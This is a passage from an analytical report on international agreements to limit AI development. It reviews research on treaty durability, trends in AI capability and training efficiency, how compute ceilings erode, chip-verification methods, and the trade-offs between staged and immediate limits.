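Agreements with inspections seem to last twice as often as those without, although the inspections achieve nothing. A researcher who compares friendly pairs of governments only with other friendly pairs will find that agreements last equally often with or without inspections. But this comparison requires a good measure of friendliness, which is hard to get because governments often hide their intentions.

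Selection can also make a useful clause look harmful. Suppose instead that 40 of the hostile pairs insist on inspections and only 10 of the friendly pairs do, and that inspections now raise every agreement's chance of lasting by 20 percentage points. Of the 50 agreements with inspections, 26 will last, compared with 34 of the 50 without.

The argument by Downs and his co-authors is another reason not to infer much from compliance with the easy first steps of a staged agreement.

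### Terms, order and pressure in peace agreements

Peace agreements are a harder test, because the parties have recently been fighting. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), Virginia Page Fortna studied whether the terms of 48 ceasefires between states in the five decades after the Second World War affected how long peace lasted. Her hazard analysis controlled for how decisively each war had ended, how costly it had been and how the two sides compared in strength.

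Fortna found that peace lasted longer after stronger agreements. Demilitarised zones, outside guarantees, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes all seemed to help. Joint commissions are institutions shared by recent enemies, which the larger studies of organisations mostly miss. Fortna's controls rule out the simplest form of selection bias, but not the possibility that governments that accepted joint commissions were already more determined to avoid another war.

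Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen, in *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005), found that ceasefires between states were more likely to fail when they were reached under pressure from a third party. They argue that an outside power can stop a war before either side has learned what it could win by fighting. Once the pressure is gone, a side that thinks it could do better has reason to resume fighting.

Kyle Beardsley found a similar trade-off in *Agreement without Peace?* (2008), a study of international crises. Mediation made peace more likely in the short run but less stable in the long run, especially when the mediator had used threats or rewards. As the mediator's influence faded, the parties became less satisfied with what they had signed.

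These two studies come closest to testing whether agreements outlast the pressure that produces them, and their results are discouraging. However, mediators may choose the most difficult disputes, which would make their settlements look weaker than they are. Mediators also apply pressure by offering money or threatening sanctions, whereas alarm about AI might change what governments themselves want. If that change lasted, a settlement reached in a period of alarm might hold better than one imposed by an outsider, but if the alarm faded, governments would be in much the same position as those whose mediator had left.

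Madhav Joshi, Erik Melander and Jason Quinn studied the order of steps directly in *Sequencing the Peace* (2017). They used the Peace Accords Matrix, a dataset that tracks how governments and rebels carry out comprehensive civil war accords signed since 1989. Earlier research had found that elections after a civil war can lead to renewed fighting. Joshi and his co-authors found that this risk was lower when the parties had first accommodated former opponents through measures such as amnesties and prisoner releases.

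An election can give one side control of the state, so the likely loser needs some protection before the vote. The equivalent in Arden and Belmont's treaty would be to give Belmont its chips, or access to Arden's data centres, before a ceiling leaves it permanently behind. But the parties to these accords chose when to take each step, so a government that releases prisoners early may simply be more committed to peace than one that delays.

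In a related study of 34 accords, *Built-in Safeguards and the Implementation of Civil War Peace Accords* (2017), Joshi, SungYong Lee and Roger Mac Ginty found that the parties carried out more of an accord if it provided for temporary power-sharing, verification and a way to settle disputes. This supports creating a staged agreement's inspectorate early, although the parties that agree to verification may again be the ones that already intended to comply.

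### Do treaties achieve their aims?

An agreement can last without doing any good. Steven Hoffman, a scholar of global health and law, led a ten-year review of research on the effects of treaties. Asked in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* whether they do, one of the researchers answered "Not really." According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects in numbers, but could combine the results of only 82.

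*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, makes an exception for trade and finance treaties, which consistently had their intended effects. It adds that enforcement mechanisms could make treaties in other fields more effective. The team found no other design feature that governments could change with a similar prospect of success. Treaties that worked did so more by changing what governments considered normal than through slow legal processes.

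If that is right, a staged agreement that leaves enforcement to a later step starts without the most promising feature. However, governments may accept penalties only where they already expect to comply, which could make enforcement look more effective than it is. The review also covers only treaties that somebody has evaluated, a tiny fraction of the more than 250,000 that exist. Many evaluations compare members with non-members. This works badly for a treaty like the Montreal Protocol, which changed what non-members did and eventually included every country.

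None of these studies separates automatic, conditional and negotiated steps across its sample, so they cannot be used to test the pattern in the North Korean, Iranian and Israeli-Palestinian cases. The samples also contain no agreement to limit a technology that is advancing as AI is. A fixed training ceiling restrains less each year as the technology advances, whereas a demilitarised zone keeps two armies the same distance apart for as long as soldiers stay out of it.

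## Does AI change too fast for agreements made in steps?

By the time the later steps of an AI agreement fall due, governments may face far stronger systems than they had in mind when they signed. Two calculations illustrate how much stronger. Both extend recent trends for three years, and those trends may not last.

### Three years of AI progress

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubled every four months, it would double nine times before a step due in three years took effect. If the best model at signing could handle one-hour tasks, the best model three years later would handle 512-hour tasks, about three months of full-time work.

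Estimates of the doubling time vary. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 89 days for the period since 2024, but at more than six months for the period since 2019. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated it at a little over four months, for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. METR considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than sixteen hours, so the most recent part of the trend is the least certain.

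The table shows how many doublings would fit into some diplomatic intervals. The longest is the negotiation of START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. It took nine years on and off, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

| Interval | Length | Doublings, if one takes four months | Doublings, if one takes seven months |
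|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl accident to the convention on early notification | 5 months | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Geneva AI talks to the next official US-China talks on AI | 28 months | 7 | 4 |
| Vienna Convention to Montreal Protocol | 30 months | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| Cuban missile crisis to the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 68 months | 17 | 9.7 |
| START negotiations | 108 months | 27 | 15.4 |

Taken literally, the START row's twenty-seven doublings would turn a one-hour task into one of about 15,000 years, so the trend would have to slow, or the measure would stop being meaningful, long before then. But even the two and a half years between the ozone treaties would be a long time in AI. Finke points out that ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, which gave governments time to study it before acting. New institutions take even longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes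 that the nuclear inspection system took decades to build, and quotes a researcher who expects AI institutions to need "years or decades".

The comparison exaggerates the problem in one respect, because a ceiling that worked would slow AI down. AI would advance at full pace mainly during the years of negotiation before any limit takes effect.

### How fast a compute ceiling wears out

In a second illustration, better methods make training three times as efficient each year. After three years, a fixed compute threshold would permit a model that would have needed 27 times as much compute at the start. If training instead became six times as efficient each year, the figure would be 216 times.

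Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) cites an estimate of about threefold a year, which is the lower rate used here. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold, so sixfold is well within the published range. The table applies these rates to the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose.

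| Yearly gain in efficiency | Original compute that a run at the ceiling would match after three years | Ceiling that would be as strict as the original after three years | Time until a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 fits under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 15 months |
| Sixfold | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 9 months |
| Sixtyfold | 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 4 months |

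Governments could keep lowering the ceiling, but at the sixfold rate it would fall below 10²² FLOP within three years. The draft lets anyone train below that level without supervision. Sixteen H100s could finish a run of that size in about three days, and the draft lets clusters that small operate outside monitored buildings. Inspectors would then have to watch universities and small companies as well as the big sites.

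Chips also get cheaper. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year as the year before. Combined with a threefold yearly improvement in methods, that would cut the cost of training a model of a given ability to about a sixtieth in three years.

A ceiling on training compute also doesn't cover what happens after training. Many newer models give better answers when they compute for longer before responding. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that all the existing legal thresholds it compares count training compute, and that none creates a duty based on the compute a model uses when it runs.

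Restrictions on research are meant to slow this erosion, and Barnett thinks governments would need some to restrain AI for more than a few months. Even a partly effective restriction would help. If it reduced the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, a fixed ceiling would permit the equivalent of 3.4 times the original compute after three years, instead of 27 times.

Some rules could apply to training itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that a treaty might limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research skill. These rules would aim to prevent the development of AI systems that can do AI research. Inspectors can interview a few thousand human experts, but interviews would reveal little once software was doing the research.

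### Why a pause becomes harder to police

Even if Arden and Belmont stop all capability research and nobody finds a better method, their pause could become less stable because both might keep installing chips. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this with a leader and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower cheats from the first day, the follower needs twelve months to catch up. If the follower waits until both have paused for a year, it has more chips and needs only 8.6 months. After a two-year pause, it needs 5.7 months.

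The time available to catch a cheat shrinks accordingly. An inspectorate that took ten months to notice cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. More inspection would help, but neither government will spend more on it than it gains from the pause. In Gan's main example, inspection can no longer be both fast enough and worth its cost once the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of inspection delays that point to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the first day.

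Gan chose many of these numbers for illustration and says that no evidence guides some of the values that governments place on survival and control, so the months are not predictions. The result also depends on a temporary lead being valuable in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of ability first after it restarts. The mechanism is still plausible, and it suggests that a treaty limiting the number of new chips, as well as their use, would slow the loss of warning time. The model does not include this remedy.

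Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, would need far longer than Gan's example allows. In it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

### Which checks exist now?

A treaty signed during a crisis could at first rely only on checks that already exist. Scher and Thiergart estimated how long various checks would take to design and put into use.

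| Method | What it would help to show | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Whether declared chips are in the right place | Could start immediately |
| Register of chips and their owners | Who claims to hold which chips | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of entrances and perimeters | Whether anyone moves chips in or out | Under 2 years |
| Recognising work from power use or network traffic, after inspectors have seen some of the code | Whether chips are training a model or running one | Under 2 years |
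| Chips that report their location | Whether chips have moved | 2–4 years |
| Re-running samples of declared training | Whether the declaration was true | 1–5 years |
| A data centre that both sides trust | The same, without leaking secrets | 1–6 years |
| Tamper-proof devices attached to chips | Whether a chip obeys the rules, without revealing its work | 2–5 years |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these figures. They also assume that governments worldwide would act with the urgency the United States showed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so progress would probably be slower under ordinary politics. They are more hopeful about substitutes, because allowing inspectors into data centres can often make up for the missing technology.

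In a laboratory test, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used electrical measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip to check whether it was doing the work its owner declared. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a device on every data cable that enters or leaves a data centre. Each device would record a short digital fingerprint of the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the matching data. The researchers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Making thousands that the United States and China would both trust is a much larger job.

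Undeclared chips are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls. Satellites can reliably spot data centres of about 10,000 H100s or more, but Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster a tenth that size could reach their proposed ceiling in twelve days. The research group Epoch AI has located the buildings that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It has traced many more chips to an owner, but it cannot name an owner for hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions.

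New chips are much easier to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors and only three firms make the memory they need. Tracking production early would stop the hidden stock from growing while governments negotiated everything else.

A step that depends on counting chips will cause fewer disputes than one that depends on judging whether a model is dangerous, because counting chips is at least similar to counting missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that arms inspectors take physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards, while AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance.

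### Copies and companies

When Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia in 2015, inspectors could confirm that it had left the country. A trained AI model is a set of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even if Belmont deleted every copy of a banned model, it could not prove to Arden that none remained.

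Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small cluster of chips can run it afterwards. Inspectors might find the chips used for training but would probably miss the small cluster. A limit therefore has to take effect before the dangerous model exists. If the ceiling took effect only after three years, Arden and Belmont could train such models lawfully in the meantime and hide copies, and each would have a reason to hurry.

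A late step in an agreement can correct some losses of government control but not others. Barnett sorts the ways governments could lose control by how hard they are to reverse. A state that refuses inspectors can change its mind, and governments can curb the influence of AI companies. Gathering up widely scattered chips would be difficult. Undoing advances in training methods, or the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model, would be almost impossible.

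Unlike nuclear weapons, the leading AI models are made by private companies, so a company often makes the first decision about a new danger. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recount in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the company shared the model with partners, eventually 150 organisations in fifteen countries, none of them Chinese. On 9 June it released a public version with safeguards. Three days later, the US government restricted foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew the public version. By mid-July the government had lifted its controls on the public version but still limited the stronger model to approved American users.

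Washington could act fast once it decided to. But an agreement between governments would have covered Mythos in time only if it had required companies to report such models before announcing them. Open models, which include almost all Chinese models, leave even less room for correction. Anyone can download and modify them, and no notice period or snapback can recall them.

### Are small first steps too slow?

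The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It advises governments against taking smaller steps first, even steps that would let them stop AI research later. It argues that the situation is already out of hand and probably won't become much clearer before it is too late. MIRI's governance researchers have nevertheless worked on such steps. Scher and colleagues sketched the six-stage path, and Barnett recommends measures that would preserve the option of a halt at fairly low cost today.

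MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, want the US-China talks to be a regular exchange between technical experts, not a negotiation. They do not want the talks to aim for a treaty or even shared norms. Each side would describe how it tests models and reduces risks, and neither would make its own precautions depend on the other's. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come up, but only after gradual confidence-building had restored some trust.

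These positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about danger and the other about politics. AI may well become uncontrollable before the United States and China trust each other, and the two countries may be unwilling to sign a ban until they do. If both are true, a staged agreement would take too long, and an immediate ban would be politically impossible.

The political claim currently has stronger evidence than the danger claim. No government with a leading AI industry has offered to stop, and the 2026 talks avoided limits. But gradual confidence-building also has a poor record, because at a four-month pace, seven doublings passed between the Geneva talks and the next official ones. The danger claim is harder to test because it concerns systems that do not exist yet.

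Theory gives only limited support to waiting for trust to build. In Joel Watson's model, partners learn about each other while the stakes are low and then decide to raise them. In AI, the stakes rise whether or not the partners choose to raise them. A promise to report the largest training runs covers more powerful models each year, so the temptation to break it may grow faster than the trust it creates.

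The most useful small steps are therefore those that shorten a later delay. A chip register started now would save months after a crisis, and a research programme on tamper-proof devices could save years. Exchanging views on testing might make both easier to agree on, but it does not replace them.

### Could the limit come first?

Finke's proposal avoids most of the delay by starting with a ceiling and settling the terms for lifting it later. Its weakness is that an unchanged ceiling would become less restrictive over the following five years. If compute efficiency triples each year, the ceiling would by then permit capabilities that once needed 243 times as much compute, or 7,776 times if efficiency grows sixfold each year. Finke accepts that a compute limit alone will not stop progress, but his plan deals with raising the ceiling and lacks the schedule it would need for lowering it.

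A limit that takes effect immediately must rely on checks that are already available. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It gives governments 120 days to move every cluster larger than sixteen H100 chips into declared facilities. If inspectors still cannot tell what the chips are doing, Barnett's last resort is to switch them off and let the rival's inspectors confirm that they are off. The owners would then lose the income from running existing models. Putting the limit first is technically feasible, but the most intrusive inspections would have to happen at the start, when the two sides trust each other least.

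### Shorter steps and agreed triggers

If steps came every six months instead of every three years, the length of tasks AI could handle would less than triple between steps (one and a half doublings at the four-month rate). In the game theory, shorter intervals also reduce the gain from cheating, because the others can respond sooner. But short steps work only if inspectors can check each one before the next begins. Legislatures can rarely approve a new agreement every six months, so the steps would also have to take effect automatically.

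Suppose Arden and Belmont's compute ceiling automatically fell by two-thirds each year to offset an expected threefold annual improvement in methods. If methods instead improved sixfold each year, then after three years the ceiling would allow systems that would originally have needed eight times the compute allowed at the start. If methods improved more slowly than expected, the ceiling would become stricter than either side intended. A schedule therefore needs a way to correct such errors.

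The thirty-day emergency power in the treaty of Scher and colleagues could do this, but the United States or China can veto any lasting change. The earlier draft from If Anyone Builds It has the same power, but lets a simple majority of a fifteen-member council keep the change after seeking consensus for at most 24 hours. Majority voting is faster, but the United States and China are the governments least likely to accept it.

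The earlier draft also contains a default that favours developers. If the agency does not respond within thirty days to notice of a medium-sized training run, the run counts as approved. The agency can extend its deadline, but an overworked office might miss deadlines as the number of runs grew. Treating silence as refusal would be safer and would give companies a reason to lobby for more inspectors.

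Gan's model suggests that the treaty could also use dates to require inspectors to detect violations faster each year, and could delay or shorten the pause if they did not. Each side could test this fairly easily by staging mock violations and timing how long inspectors take to detect them.

### Waiting for the next incident

The last option is to take small steps now and expect new incidents to restore the pressure. This is more plausible for AI than it was for nuclear weapons because AI changes faster. Earlier alarm had faded before the break-ins of 2026, but they came less than three years after the Bletchley summit, and more capable agents could cause more of them.

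An incident would have to frighten governments but leave the danger within their control. A four-day failure of payment systems might do that. The release of a model that could help people make biological weapons would not, because a ceiling on new training would not affect the copies already released. Governments may also respond to an attack by trying to build stronger AI before their rivals do.

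Even a suitable incident would help only governments that had prepared for it. If the alarm lasted a year, they could use inspectors and chip registers, which Scher and Thiergart think could be ready in that time. Tamper-proof devices would not be ready in time unless engineers had started work on them at least one year, and perhaps four, before the incident.
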